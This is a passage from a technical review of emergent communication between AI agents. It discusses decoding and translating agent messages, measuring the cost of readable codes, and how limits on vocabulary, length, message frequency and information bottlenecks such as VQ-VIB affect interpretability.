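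| Symbols for a number, with the position symbol blanked | 22% ± 2 | 28% |
| Symbols for a number and for its position | 30% ± 21 | 78% |

The receiver achieved over 78% accuracy with parts of the dictionary, according to the paper's abstract. That was the best result for messages composed of a number and a position; the mean was 30%. The analysts did much better with the fixed phrases for the ends of the sequence, but those situations made up only 1% to 2% of the data. These accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because Lipinski and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

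The analysts could speak a small part of the code reliably and most of it badly, although the agents almost never failed. One possible reason is that the right symbol depends on its neighbours, much as English speakers say "pilot a plane" but "drive a car". Combining dictionary entries at random would miss this.

Still, this is the most informative of the decoding tests discussed here. In a few pairs, adding the position symbols raised accuracy from near chance to over 75%, which is good evidence that the analysts had understood those symbols. Without the receiver's answers, they could not have known which dictionary entries worked. A report of such a test should also give the dictionary's coverage, meaning the share of ordinary situations it can describe, because a dictionary with only three entries would score 100% if all three were correct.

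### Automatic translation and rule extraction

Building a dictionary this way requires a list of candidate meanings, which is hard to write for photographs. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to do without such a list. Their agents played referential games with photographs of everyday scenes, using six-symbol messages and nine distractors. The researchers then trained a translation system on the recorded messages and a separate collection of English captions, without telling it which message belonged with which caption. Such a system learns partly by back-translation, in which it translates a message into English and back and is trained to recover the original.

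The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a text shares with reference captions. Translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Levy and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. Translations from untrained agents scored 0.15, the best translations 0.19 and real captions 0.29, so the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents and real captions.

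Fluency is a poor guide to whether such a translation is right. One translation added a mouse that wasn't in the picture. When the researchers tested the system on Chinese captions, it translated a caption about two zebras strolling on the grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". The comparison with untrained agents doesn't rule out this kind of error, because the translations of their messages shared no word sequences with the training captions and so failed as captions of any picture. A stricter control would score each translation against the captions of a different picture. If the score hardly drops, the system has learned to write plausible captions but makes little use of the message.

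A translation may fit the picture without capturing what the message conveys. Levy and colleagues suspect that when all the pictures in the game showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes, the agents relied on camera angle, background and object size. Agents can even learn to play with images of random noise. The researchers suggest translating messages into English and back into the agents' code, then checking whether the receiver still understands them, but leave this to future work.

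The experiment does show that codes can differ in how easily they translate even when the agents perform about equally well. Game accuracy was 78% with distractors from other categories and 77% with distractors from the same broad group, such as a cow when the target is a giraffe, but BLEU dropped from 9.2 to 6.1. The two disentanglement scores were negatively correlated with translation quality, which is another reason not to use a structure score in place of a decoding test.

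Rule extraction is less ambitious than full translation. The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, from January 2026, groups all messages by the value of one attribute, such as "the first shape is a circle". It looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol, records positions that vary together as a combination, and discards positions whose symbol never changes across all messages. The result is a list of patterns and the attribute values that go with them.

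On simple drawings of two shapes, the algorithm found 6 to 10 rules per sender, depending on how the network processed the image. For one set of senders, it found that seven of the ten message positions never changed. The other three partly described the shapes, such as whether both were filled in, and no rule covered where the shapes were relative to each other. These findings can help explain why the receivers picked the right drawing only 24% to 36% of the time.

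On photographs of people, animals and round objects, the agents reached about 95% accuracy, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm found more rules here, between 12 and 25 per sender. For at least one sender, each rule tied a whole phrase to a single value, such as one sequence for "skateboarding". The number of rules is therefore a bad measure of interpretability.

A message can carry information even when the algorithm finds no rule for it. For example, a sender that alternates between two symbols for red would have no constant position for red, so the algorithm would find nothing. The rules were not tested on the receivers, so it is also unclear which rules matter to the task.

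For a system with known attributes, the best choice is probably to draft a dictionary with rule extraction or the association measure, then test it by using it to write messages to the receiver. For natural images, unsupervised translation is worth trying as a source of guesses to check. If human operators will read the messages, people should also be tested on how well they can interpret them. None of these three evaluations had people use the dictionary, the translations or the rules to interpret new messages.

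### Agents that succeed while meaning different things

All of this takes for granted that there is one code to decode. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, found that two agents can coordinate perfectly while using the same symbols in opposite ways. In their game, the sender sees a red or green light and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Suppose red calls for opening it and green for closing it. The agents take turns in the two roles and share the reward, but the sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the light. They can then settle on this:

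| Symbol | Agent 1 sends, agent 2 acts | Agent 2 sends, agent 1 acts |
|---|---|---|
| x | red, opens | green, closes |
| y | green, closes | red, opens |

The agents succeed in every round. Agent 1 sends "x" when the switch should open, but closes the switch when it receives "x" from agent 2. Someone who compiled a dictionary from agent 1's messages would misread every message from agent 2.

Over 1,000 repetitions, pairs always ended up with full reward, but in just 49% of rounds the receiver did what the sender itself would have done on receiving that symbol. In about 40% of the runs the two agents almost always agreed in this sense, and in another 40% they almost never did.

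The mismatch became visible when a third agent joined. It couldn't learn what "x" meant, because the meaning depended on which agent sent it. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was still only 0.80 out of 1. When three agents trained together from the start and every pair interacted, they agreed 98% of the time, and a fourth agent could join without trouble. But if two of the three never interacted during training, agreement was back to 50%, so having more agents was not enough by itself.

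These agents were small lookup tables with separate memories for sending and receiving, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with neural networks. The mismatch can't arise if one agent only sends and the other only receives. But the experiment does show that success is evidence about a particular pair in particular roles, and only weak evidence of shared meaning. Where agents both send and receive, an evaluator should test a dictionary on each sender separately and test pairs that haven't trained together. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest preventing the problem between two agents by adding a third during training and removing it afterwards.

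### Measuring the cost fairly

To find out what a readable code costs, an evaluator needs several groups of agents, all trained from scratch:

- agents that communicate freely, with no intervention;
- the same agents with the intervention, at several strengths;
- the same agents without a usable channel;
- agents with the intervention but no usable channel, if the intervention also gives them something to learn from, such as descriptions of their surroundings.

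The silent agents show what communication is worth in the task. If free communication gives a success rate of 90%, the readable code 84% and silence 60%, then the intervention costs 6 points, or a fifth of the benefit of communicating:

$$\text{relative cost}=\frac{R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{readable}}}{R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{silent}}}$$

If agents also score 84% without communicating, the same 6-point drop means the readable code is useless. *HiComm* (2026) uses a similar scale, with agents that can't communicate at the bottom and agents that see everything at the top. The group with the intervention but no channel helps check whether a higher reward comes from better communication, since, as Lowe and colleagues point out, it can come from better action choices alone.

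The groups should be as alike as possible in everything else. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control* (2023) does this by rebuilding a rival method on top of the same learning algorithm, so that only the communication mechanism differs. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023), the silent group has the same architecture minus the communication network, which also leaves it with fewer weights. Keeping that network and feeding it random messages throughout training avoids the difference in weights. All groups should also get the same amount of training and tuning.

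A weak baseline can make it seem that readable messages don't reduce task performance. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) compares agents whose messages must let someone reconstruct what the sender saw with agents trained on reward alone. The reward-only agents had trouble learning to communicate. Beating them shows that the extra training helps, but a well-trained code without the reconstruction requirement might have done better than either. The paper partly addresses this by including a baseline with extra incentives for signalling and listening.

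A poor comparison can also make readability seem to reduce performance more than it does. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, agents needed 43.2 steps with a hand-made code and 28.7 with a learned one, a penalty of about 50%. They started in the corners of a five-by-five grid and had to stand on a treasure together. Both could see the treasure, so each could have walked there in at most eight moves and waited, without any communication. Even the faster group took more than three times as long. Random exploratory moves would account for some of that, but 500 episodes of training were probably too few, and the experiment may mostly have measured how quickly the two groups learn.

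The experiment had no comparison group that sent no messages, which would have shown whether the messages helped, and only the agents with the learned code had a trainable message network. The paper also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for a channel with four symbols, where the maximum is 2 bits. It tested only one readable code, which gave the treasure's rough direction from the sender, so the results don't show how well a better-designed readable code would have worked.

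Testing a single strength is misleading in a similar way. A very weak penalty seems free because it does nothing, and a very strong one may ruin performance when half the strength would have made the code nearly as readable. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) gives results for four strengths of a penalty on the information in messages:

| Penalty strength | Success rate | Message size in bits | Redundancy (1 is best) |
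|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | 148 | 2.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.986 | 122 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 69.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 64 | 1.0 |

Success and compactness improve together across the full range of penalties, although testing only 0.001 would suggest that the penalty makes little difference. The strongest penalty gave the best result, so the sweep should have continued until performance fell. Measuring redundancy also can't replace a decoding test, because a code with a value of 1, where tokens match observations and intentions one to one, can still be completely arbitrary.

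Decoding accuracy should be plotted against reward, with a separate dot for each training run, coloured by the strength of the intervention, and lines for the silent and the free agents. Averages alone would have hidden the split in Kondylidis and colleagues' pairs and the gap between 30% and 78% in Lipinski and colleagues' dictionary test. Two interventions can be compared by their rewards at equal decoding accuracy, or by their decoding accuracy at equal reward.

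Researchers can choose a setting from the plot by deciding how accurately people need to decode the messages, then taking the setting with the highest reward among those that reach this level. They should then train it again with new random seeds and report those results, because the best of many runs usually did well partly by luck.

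## Limiting the channel: discrete symbols, vocabulary, length and frequency

Before training starts, a designer has to decide whether messages are made of discrete symbols or real numbers, how many different symbols there are, how many a message can contain, and how often an agent may send a message. These limits are easy to set and need no human data, but most of the evidence about them comes from small networks. Bailey and colleagues estimate that most senders in the work they survey have fewer than 5.6 million parameters, the size of a vision model designed for mobile phones.

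### Symbols or real numbers

Vectors of real numbers are the easiest messages to train because gradients pass straight through them, but they are the hardest to compile into a dictionary of meanings because practically every message is different. With a fixed set of symbols, an analyst can collect all the situations in which the sender used symbol 7 and look for what they have in common.

Restricting messages to discrete symbols can reduce reward. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021), one agent guided another to one of two randomly placed landmarks. Only the guide saw the landmarks, and only the moving agent knew which one was the target, so both had to communicate. The reward was minus the distance to the target. Agents with continuous messages scored -97.8, while agents with five ordinary symbols, too few to describe an exact location,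 scored -111.8, about 14% worse.

More possible messages can remove this loss. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, let the sender produce a vector of real numbers, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and rounded each number to one of a few evenly spaced levels. Rounding blocks gradients, so they either calculated the gradient as if no rounding had happened or rounded only after training. Accuracy was nearly the same either way. The comparison below uses, for each game, the network design that suited Gumbel-softmax better:

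| Task | Candidates | Continuous | Quantised | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with four attributes | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Photographs | 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Bank customers' queries | 77 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Matching queries to intents | 77 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

In the object game, Gumbel-softmax agents had a million possible messages for 10,000 objects, so the channel was big enough. Carmeli and colleagues attribute the agents' poor results to the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete messages. They also found that the straight-through version, which had helped Havrylov and Titov, made results worse. If discrete agents do badly, quantisation is therefore worth trying before concluding that symbols hurt performance too much.

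But quantised messages are not necessarily readable, and Carmeli and colleagues report no measure of interpretability. In the object game, their messages contained at least 100 numbers with ten levels each, although four would be enough to give the four attributes. Even with two levels, accuracy did not peak until messages had 50 numbers, which allows about $10^{15}$ different messages. A dictionary for such a code is hardly easier to write than one for messages made of real numbers. In the last task in the table, however, messages of ten numbers with two levels each gave 91% accuracy, one point below the best result. The sender used about 200 different messages, few enough for an analyst to go through by hand.

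Ordinary symbols are also all equally different from one another, so knowing what eight of them mean doesn't help in working out the ninth. Tucker and colleagues therefore gave each symbol a learned position in a continuous space. The sender still chooses from a fixed list, but the receiver gets the coordinates of the chosen symbol, called a prototype. In a task with nine landmarks in three clusters, prototypes for neighbouring landmarks ended up close together. Without noise, this made almost no difference to reward (-65, against -66 for ordinary symbols). With noise in the channel, prototypes scored -100 and ordinary symbols -132, because a misread prototype usually led to a landmark near the correct one. Prototypes did not help with the two random landmarks, where they scored -113.6.

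To test whether people could use these positions, Tucker and colleagues trained agents on pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They showed participants a map of eight prototypes with English labels and one without, and asked which of two pictures the unlabelled one referred to. Participants chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, one picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so participants only needed to tell the two groups apart. The researchers had built this distinction into the training reward by treating confusion within either group as a smaller mistake.

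Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, tested prototypes in a task where a lost child sends a symbol for its location to a parent searching a grid. Seventy-six people played both roles with an agent as their partner. Half used prototypes laid out on a map, and the other half used ordinary symbols in a random layout. Teams needed 12.74 steps on average with prototypes and 13.64 without. The difference was significant when the person played the child (13.09 against 14.54), but not when the person played the parent and had to interpret the agent's symbols. This is good evidence that prototypes help people send messages in a code, but not that they help people interpret them.

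### Vocabulary and memory

If there are enough symbols for every object, agents have no need to reuse them. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied this with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent sees the object, such as a green dotted square. A questioning agent has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and style, and only the questioner knows which two. They exchange two questions and two answers of one symbol each, so both agents send and receive. Training used 80% of the objects:

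| Symbols for questions / answers | Answerer's memory | Trained objects, both values right | Held-out objects, both right | Held-out objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | kept | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 / 12 | kept | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 / 4 | wiped after each round | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Guessing would get both values right about 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time.

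With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as an arbitrary code for the object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. The agents did badly on held-out objects because they had no agreed codes for them.

The agents had twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for one word per colour, shape and style, but did not use them that way. The questioner conveyed the whole task with its first question, and the answerer used its two answers in combination to identify one of 16 pairs of values. The second answer meant nothing without the first, and the same symbol stood for different things in different tasks.

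In the smallest setting, the answerer could no longer tell which round it was in or remember the earlier question, so each answer had to make sense as a reply to the current question alone. The questioner used "X" to ask for colour, "Y" for shape and "Z" for style. The answer "1" always meant blue after "X" and triangle after "Y". An outsider could write this code as a table of 12 entries and predict the conversation about any object. Most remaining errors on held-out objects occurred when the answerer gave the wrong value in reply to the right question.

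These restrictions did not reduce accuracy on trained objects, and they nearly tripled it on held-out ones. But the last step both cut the answer vocabulary from 12 symbols to four and wiped the memory, and Kottur and colleagues did not test four symbols with the memory intact. Two answers from four symbols still allow 16 combinations, enough to give each of the 16 pairs of values an arbitrary code, so the smaller vocabulary alone might not have raised accuracy on held-out objects.

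Wiping memory would also remove information that agents need in tasks where they have to build on earlier messages.

### Message length and network size

Longer messages, unlike larger vocabularies, give the sender room to describe one attribute at a time. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) varied message length and vocabulary size separately. Their agents saw drawings of a heart with eight possible horizontal positions, eight vertical positions and eight rotations, and trained on half of the 512 combinations.

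Topographic similarity on trained drawings rose as the maximum message length increased from 3 to 20 symbols, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.65. Accuracy on held-out combinations also rose strongly with maximum length when their values were spread across each range (correlations of 0.77 and 0.87), but there was no significant effect when the values all came from one end of each range.

Denamganaï and Walker have thin evidence for describing larger vocabularies as "marginally detrimental". Of the eight correlations they calculated between vocabulary size and topographic similarity, only two were significant, both negative. The only significant correlation between vocabulary size and held-out accuracy was positive (0.51). Their largest vocabulary had 100 symbols for 512 drawings, so the sender still had to combine symbols. Kottur and colleagues' largest vocabulary had a symbol for every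 object, which may be why it did more damage.

A channel can also be too small for a structured code even though agents can solve the task perfectly. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, explain this with five shapes in five colours and messages made of bits. An arbitrary numbering of the 25 objects takes 5 bits, because $2^5=32$. A code with separate bits for shape and colour takes 3 bits for each, or 6 in total. In general, if attribute $i$ has $n_i$ values, the two kinds of code need

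$$\left\lceil \log_2 \prod_i n_i \right\rceil \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \left\lceil \log_2 n_i \right\rceil$$

bits, where the brackets mean rounding up. The structured code needs a slightly bigger channel because it rounds up once per attribute. In return, the agents have to remember only 10 entries instead of 25.

Resnick and colleagues tested this in a reconstruction game with six attributes of ten values each. The formulas give 20 bits for distinguishing the objects and 24 for the structured code. They varied the channel from 19 to 25 bits and the networks from 72,000 to about 1.5 million parameters. The smallest networks solved the task only when the channel had room for the structured code, while larger networks needed only enough bits to distinguish the objects.

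Resnick and colleagues had also expected very large networks to memorise the objects and develop unstructured codes, but found no evidence of this. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) nevertheless cites them as showing that too much capacity leads to memorisation, and uses this to justify a narrow channel. According to Bailey and colleagues, a regular code can be easier to learn than a long list even for a network that could store the list.

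The best starting point is therefore a vocabulary about as large as the number of values of the largest attribute, with messages somewhat longer than the number of attributes. For the hearts, that would be eight symbols and perhaps six positions. The minimum of three positions seems too tight, since Denamganaï and Walker found that minimum-size channels led to less structure and slower learning than channels with 100 symbols and 20 positions. There is little reason to shrink the networks for readability.

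### A transformer with a small vocabulary

Bhardwaj (2025), in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, combined a small vocabulary with a newer type of network. The sender and the receiver are separate transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and no gradients pass between them. In one task they had six letters for six shapes in two colours. Part of the resulting code was:

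| Colour | Diagonal cross | Vertical line | Upright cross | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | e | b | be | d |
| Blue | a | c | ca | f |

Each letter for a red shape has a blue counterpart, and the word for an upright cross combines the words for a vertical line and a diagonal cross. The code looks fairly readable, but Bhardwaj judged its readability by inspection and did not compute a structure score or run a decoding test.

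The performance figures come from a different task, in which the sender saw a survivor on a three-by-three grid and sent three letters, from an alphabet of three, to a rescuer who could not see the survivor. The rescuer saved 65% of survivors, compared with 34% for a baseline. With an obstacle on the grid, these figures fell to 39% and 32%.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability, because Bhardwaj does not say what the baseline is. Measuring how much a readable code lowers performance would require testing the same transformers with continuous messages. Recurrent networks using the same letters would show how much the transformers helped. The result of 0.65 is also low for this channel, which allowed 27 messages for nine squares, all within the rescuer's four-move limit. The agents had learned to indicate only two regions of the grid, so their training limited the result.

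### How often agents send messages

Agents that communicate at every step produce far more messages than a person can follow, and many are redundant. A common remedy is a gate, a small part of the network that controls whether the agent sends a message at each step. Gates are hard to train because an agent that stops sending messages too early in training never learns how its messages can help.

Karten and colleagues address this with a method called Enforcers, which introduces the restriction in three phases:

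1. The gate stays open, so the agents learn to communicate at every step.
2. Once they succeed often enough, the gate starts making its own decisions, with a bonus for communicating so that it does not close at once.
3. Once they succeed often enough again, the reward depends on how far the share of steps with a message, $c$, is from a budget, $b$.

The deviation in the last phase is $(b-c)/b$ below the budget and $(b-c)/(1-b)$ above it. The method also accounts for how quickly the deviation is changing and how much has accumulated. The agents did not converge to the budget when the settings were outside carefully chosen ranges.

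The agents played two games. In one, up to ten cars have to cross a junction without seeing each other. In the other, predators search a grid for prey. All but the first row used prototypes:

| Messages | Junction, easy | Junction, medium | Predators, small grid (reward) | Predators, large grid (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, every step | 99.3% | 99.7% | 2.25 | 7.64 |
| Prototypes, every step | 99.3% | 95.9% | 2.18 | 7.13 |
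| Prototypes, ordinary gate | 97.7% | 92.0% | 0.94 | 5.69 |
| Prototypes, Enforcers | 98.3% | 94.7% | 2.07 | 7.22 |

Enforcers worked much better than an ordinary gate. Karten and colleagues describe the loss as minimal or absent, which is fair when the baseline is sending prototypes at every step. Compared with continuous messages, however, failures at the medium junction rose from 3 to 53 per 1,000 attempts. Most of that increase came from the switch to prototypes, which alone raised failures to 41. A stricter budget, under which cars sent messages at 26% of steps, raised failures to 69. Without silent agents for comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit of communication was lost.

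Sending fewer messages did help people in a second experiment, in which 126 participants each drove one car while agents drove the others. Participants succeeded in 74.6% of trials when the agents communicated at every step, 80.1% with a budget of 50%, and 79.1% with a budget of 30%. Reaction times were shortest with the 50% budget, at 0.98 seconds, compared with 1.12 seconds for full communication and 1.16 for the 30% budget. The difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the test treated all 2,408 trials as independent, although each person contributed about 20. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than the p-value implies.

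The software translated the messages into warning triangles on a map, so participants did not have to decode anything. The experiment is therefore evidence about how much information people can handle, not about how readable the code is. Sparse messages may even be harder to decode. The cars tended to signal their arrival and then send messages only at key points, which required the other cars to store what they had already received. An analyst would need the whole history to understand a late message, and would also have to interpret the silences. For a system with human teammates, allowing messages on about half the steps is a reasonable first choice, but this limit should be tested with the people who will use the system.

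### Recognising a channel that is too wide or too narrow

The clearest sign that a channel is too wide is a large gap between training and held-out accuracy, such as the 100% and 25.6% that Kottur and colleagues found with their largest vocabulary. Other possible signs are several unrelated messages for the same object, or answers from the sender that don't depend on the question. A separate message for every object doesn't show that the channel is too wide, since a perfectly structured code has that too.

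When the channel is too narrow, accuracy is usually low even on objects seen in training, and objects that the receiver needs to tell apart share a message. With only three ordinary symbols for nine landmarks, Tucker and colleagues' agents scored -96 and could only indicate the right cluster. Agents with nine prototypes scored -60. Shared messages are fine when the task doesn't require the distinction, as with bank queries that have the same intent.

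Low accuracy can come from a training problem as well as a narrow channel, and counting the distinct messages agents use helps to identify the cause. In the object game, Carmeli and colleagues' Gumbel-softmax agents used only 58 messages for 1,000 test objects when each message was a single symbol, so that channel was too narrow. With six symbols per message they used 948, but accuracy with 10,000 candidates was still only 15%, so a wider channel would probably not have helped.

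| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High trained accuracy, much lower held-out accuracy | The agents have memorised a list of objects | Fewer symbols, with the same message length |
| The meaning of a symbol depends on the round | The sender uses its memory to stretch the vocabulary | Wiping the memory, if each message can stand alone |
| Low trained accuracy, with many objects sharing a message | Too few possible messages | Longer messages first, then more symbols |
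| Low trained accuracy, although most objects have their own message | Training has failed | Quantised messages or another training method |
| High trained accuracy without structure, in a channel barely large enough for all objects | There is no room for a structured code | Slightly longer messages |

The last case is easy to mistake for memorisation in a wide channel, but shrinking the vocabulary would make it worse. If the attributes are known, researchers can use the two formulas for the number of bits to tell which case applies before retraining.

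## Penalising the information a message carries

A limit on vocabulary or length caps the information a message could carry, and the designer has to guess the right cap before training. The alternative is to penalise the sender for the information its messages actually carry. The channel can then start with a high capacity, and training removes distinctions whose benefit to the task is smaller than their penalty. This approach comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of compression that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. It matters for interpretability because human vocabularies seem to fit the same theory.

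### The information bottleneck

Someone describing a paint colour over the phone could use a separate word for each of 330 equally likely shades. The listener would then know the exact shade, but each word would carry $\log_2 330$, or about 8.4, bits. If the speaker could say only "light" or "dark", each word would carry at most one bit, and the listener would have only a vague idea of the colour.

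The bottleneck puts a number on both sides of this trade-off. Complexity is the mutual information between the intended meaning $M$ and the word $W$. Informativeness is the mutual information between the word and $Y$, the thing the speaker has in mind. It is high when the listener's idea ends up close to the speaker's, whatever the listener then does with it. "Blue" is equally clear in "avoid the blue box" and "find a blue cup". The best vocabularies minimise

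$$I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much informativeness is worth. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the best choice is a single word for everything, which carries no information. As $\beta$ rises, categories split, until every meaning has its own word. Each level of complexity therefore has a maximum possible informativeness.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, compared this limit with how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. All the languages came close to the limit. They also resembled the optimal artificial vocabularies at the corresponding values of $\beta$, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical. When the researchers measured complexity by the number of common colour words instead of bits, the dissimilarity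 was 0.47. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), linguists have since applied the theory to tense, to words such as "this" and "that", and to systems of grammatical person.

### A price for each bit

If human vocabularies lie near the limit, agents trained towards it may end up with categories that people recognise. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, tested this by adding both quantities to the task reward. Their agents maximise

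$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y)]\;-\;\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2\big]\;-\;\lambda_C\,I(x;c)$$

Here $x$ is the sender's input, $c$ the message, $y$ the receiver's action and $U$ the utility, or reward. A decoder network reconstructs the input from the message as $\hat x$, so a smaller squared error means a more informative message. The last term is complexity. If only $\lambda_U$ is non-zero, agents develop whatever code suits the task; with only $\lambda_I$, they describe the input in full; and with only $\lambda_C$, their messages carry no information.

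In a small example, eight equally likely objects stand in a row at positions 1 to 8, and the receiver has to pick the target from two candidates. With eight words, a message carries 3 bits and the receiver is always right. If each pair of neighbours shares a word (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), four words are enough and a message carries 2 bits. A random distractor shares the target's word one time in seven, and then the receiver has to guess, so accuracy falls to $1-\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac12$, or 92.9%. If the distractor always shares the target's word, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as with no message.

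| Code | Bits | Accuracy, random distractor | Accuracy, neighbour as distractor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight words | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Four words, shared by neighbours | 2 | 92.9% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Four words, shared by 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and so on | 2 | 92.9% | 100% | 4 |
| Two words, for odd and even positions | 1 | 78.6% | 100% | 5 |

The weight $\lambda_C$ is the amount of reward deducted per bit. Suppose the reward is accuracy, with $\lambda_U=1$ and $\lambda_I=0$. With random distractors, eight words score $1-3\lambda_C$ and four words shared by neighbours score $0.929-2\lambda_C$, so dropping the third bit improves the score once $\lambda_C$ exceeds 0.071. When the distractor is always the neighbour, dropping it improves the score only if $\lambda_C$ exceeds 0.5. The loss in accuracy is seven times as large, although the objects, the words and the number of bits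 are the same. A reported 7% loss from compressing messages to two bits therefore applies only to the task on which it was measured.

The squared error determines which objects share a word. With random distractors, the two four-word codes are equal in accuracy and bits, so only the squared error distinguishes them. A word for "1 or 2" is easier to understand than a word for "1 or 5".

When the neighbour is always the distractor, the perfect code that carries the least information has one word for odd positions and one for even, which takes one bit per message. Without $\lambda_I$, it beats the eight-word code whenever information is penalised, but an outsider who learned it would still have little idea where the target was. With $\lambda_I=1$, a code with one word for the left half of the row and one for the right half always scores better than the odd-even code. It also takes one bit per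 message and gives a rough location, which is useful for many purposes, but its accuracy in this task is 50% instead of 100%.

Agents may also give several objects the same name when there is no penalty on the information their messages carry. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents had to agree on names for eight objects, and most senders used six or fewer distinct messages. The receivers decoded these nearly as well as any fixed dictionary could, so ambiguous names hurt performance more than poor decoding did.

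### How VQ-VIB sends and prices a message

The architecture that Tucker and colleagues built for this objective is called the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck, or VQ-VIB. One message goes through these steps:

1. The sender's network takes in $x$ and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud in a space of a few dimensions.
2. The sender draws a random point $z$ from the cloud.
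3. It replaces $z$ with the nearest of $K$ vectors in a codebook. That vector is the message $c$.
4. The decoder rebuilds the input from $c$, which gives the reconstruction error.
5. The receiver's policy network takes in $c$ and the receiver's own observation and picks an action, which gives the reward.

The codebook vectors are also learned. Extra loss terms pull each vector towards the points that are rounded to it, and another small term favours codes that use few vectors. The straight-through method lets gradients skip the rounding in step 3. Carmeli and colleagues also use rounding to quantise messages, but their training did not penalise the bits a message carries.

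Calculating $I(x;c)$ exactly is impractical for large inputs, so VQ-VIB penalises an upper bound:

$$I(x;c)\;\le\; I(x;z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big]$$

The left inequality holds because the message depends on the input only through $z$, and rounding a point can lose information but not add any. In the right inequality, $q(z\mid x)$ is the cloud for input $x$, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ equals the average divergence between each input's cloud and the mixture of all the clouds. Replacing the mixture with any fixed distribution $r$ cannot make this average smaller.

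Tucker and colleagues take $r$ to be a standard Gaussian, centred on zero with a spread of 1. Each dimension of a cloud with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ then costs

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

which is in natural units, so dividing by $\ln 2$ gives bits. A cloud is expensive if it lies far from the centre or is very narrow, and distance and narrowness are what keep messages apart. As the price rises, the clouds widen and drift together, and some codebook vectors go out of use.

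For example, let two equally likely inputs have clouds centred on -1 and 1 with a spread of 0.5, and put a codebook vector at each centre. The penalty is 1.18 bits, but the message carries only 0.84 bits because the sampled point falls nearer the wrong vector 2.3% of the time. The penalty is never lower than the information the message carries, but it can be higher, so its value shouldn't be reported as the number of bits sent.

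*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) applies the same trade-off between distortion and bits to agents that exchange messages under bandwidth limits.

### Rewards in the navigation worlds

Tucker and colleagues adapted two worlds from their 2021 work on prototypes. The sender sees where the target is and sends one message at the start, and the receiver has to go to the target. The target is either at one of nine fixed landmarks or at a random location. The reward is minus the receiver's distance from the target. The researchers compared VQ-VIB with continuous vectors, prototypes and one-hot messages, which are ordinary symbols with no position in space. All four had the same kind of decoder and the same three-part objective.

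With no penalty on bits, raising $\lambda_I$ made every type of agent learn faster and reach a higher reward. This is good evidence that a reconstruction term can help with training, but the worlds suited it in two ways. The decoder had to reconstruct the target's location, which was exactly what the receiver needed to know. Also, no gradients passed from the receiver to the sender, so the decoder gave the sender a much more direct training signal than the reward could.

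A reconstruction term can reward the sender for conveying more information than the task requires. In a colour game in the supplementary material of Tucker and colleagues' paper, the sender sees both the target and the distractor. Naming the target would be enough to win, but the reconstruction term also rewards describing the distractor.

Raising $\lambda_C$ lowered both complexity and reward for all four types of message. In *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning*, a penalty on information raised the success rate, but the messages there started at 148 bits and contained a lot of redundancy. The navigation messages had little redundancy to remove, because they carried only a few bits, nearly all about the location the receiver needed.

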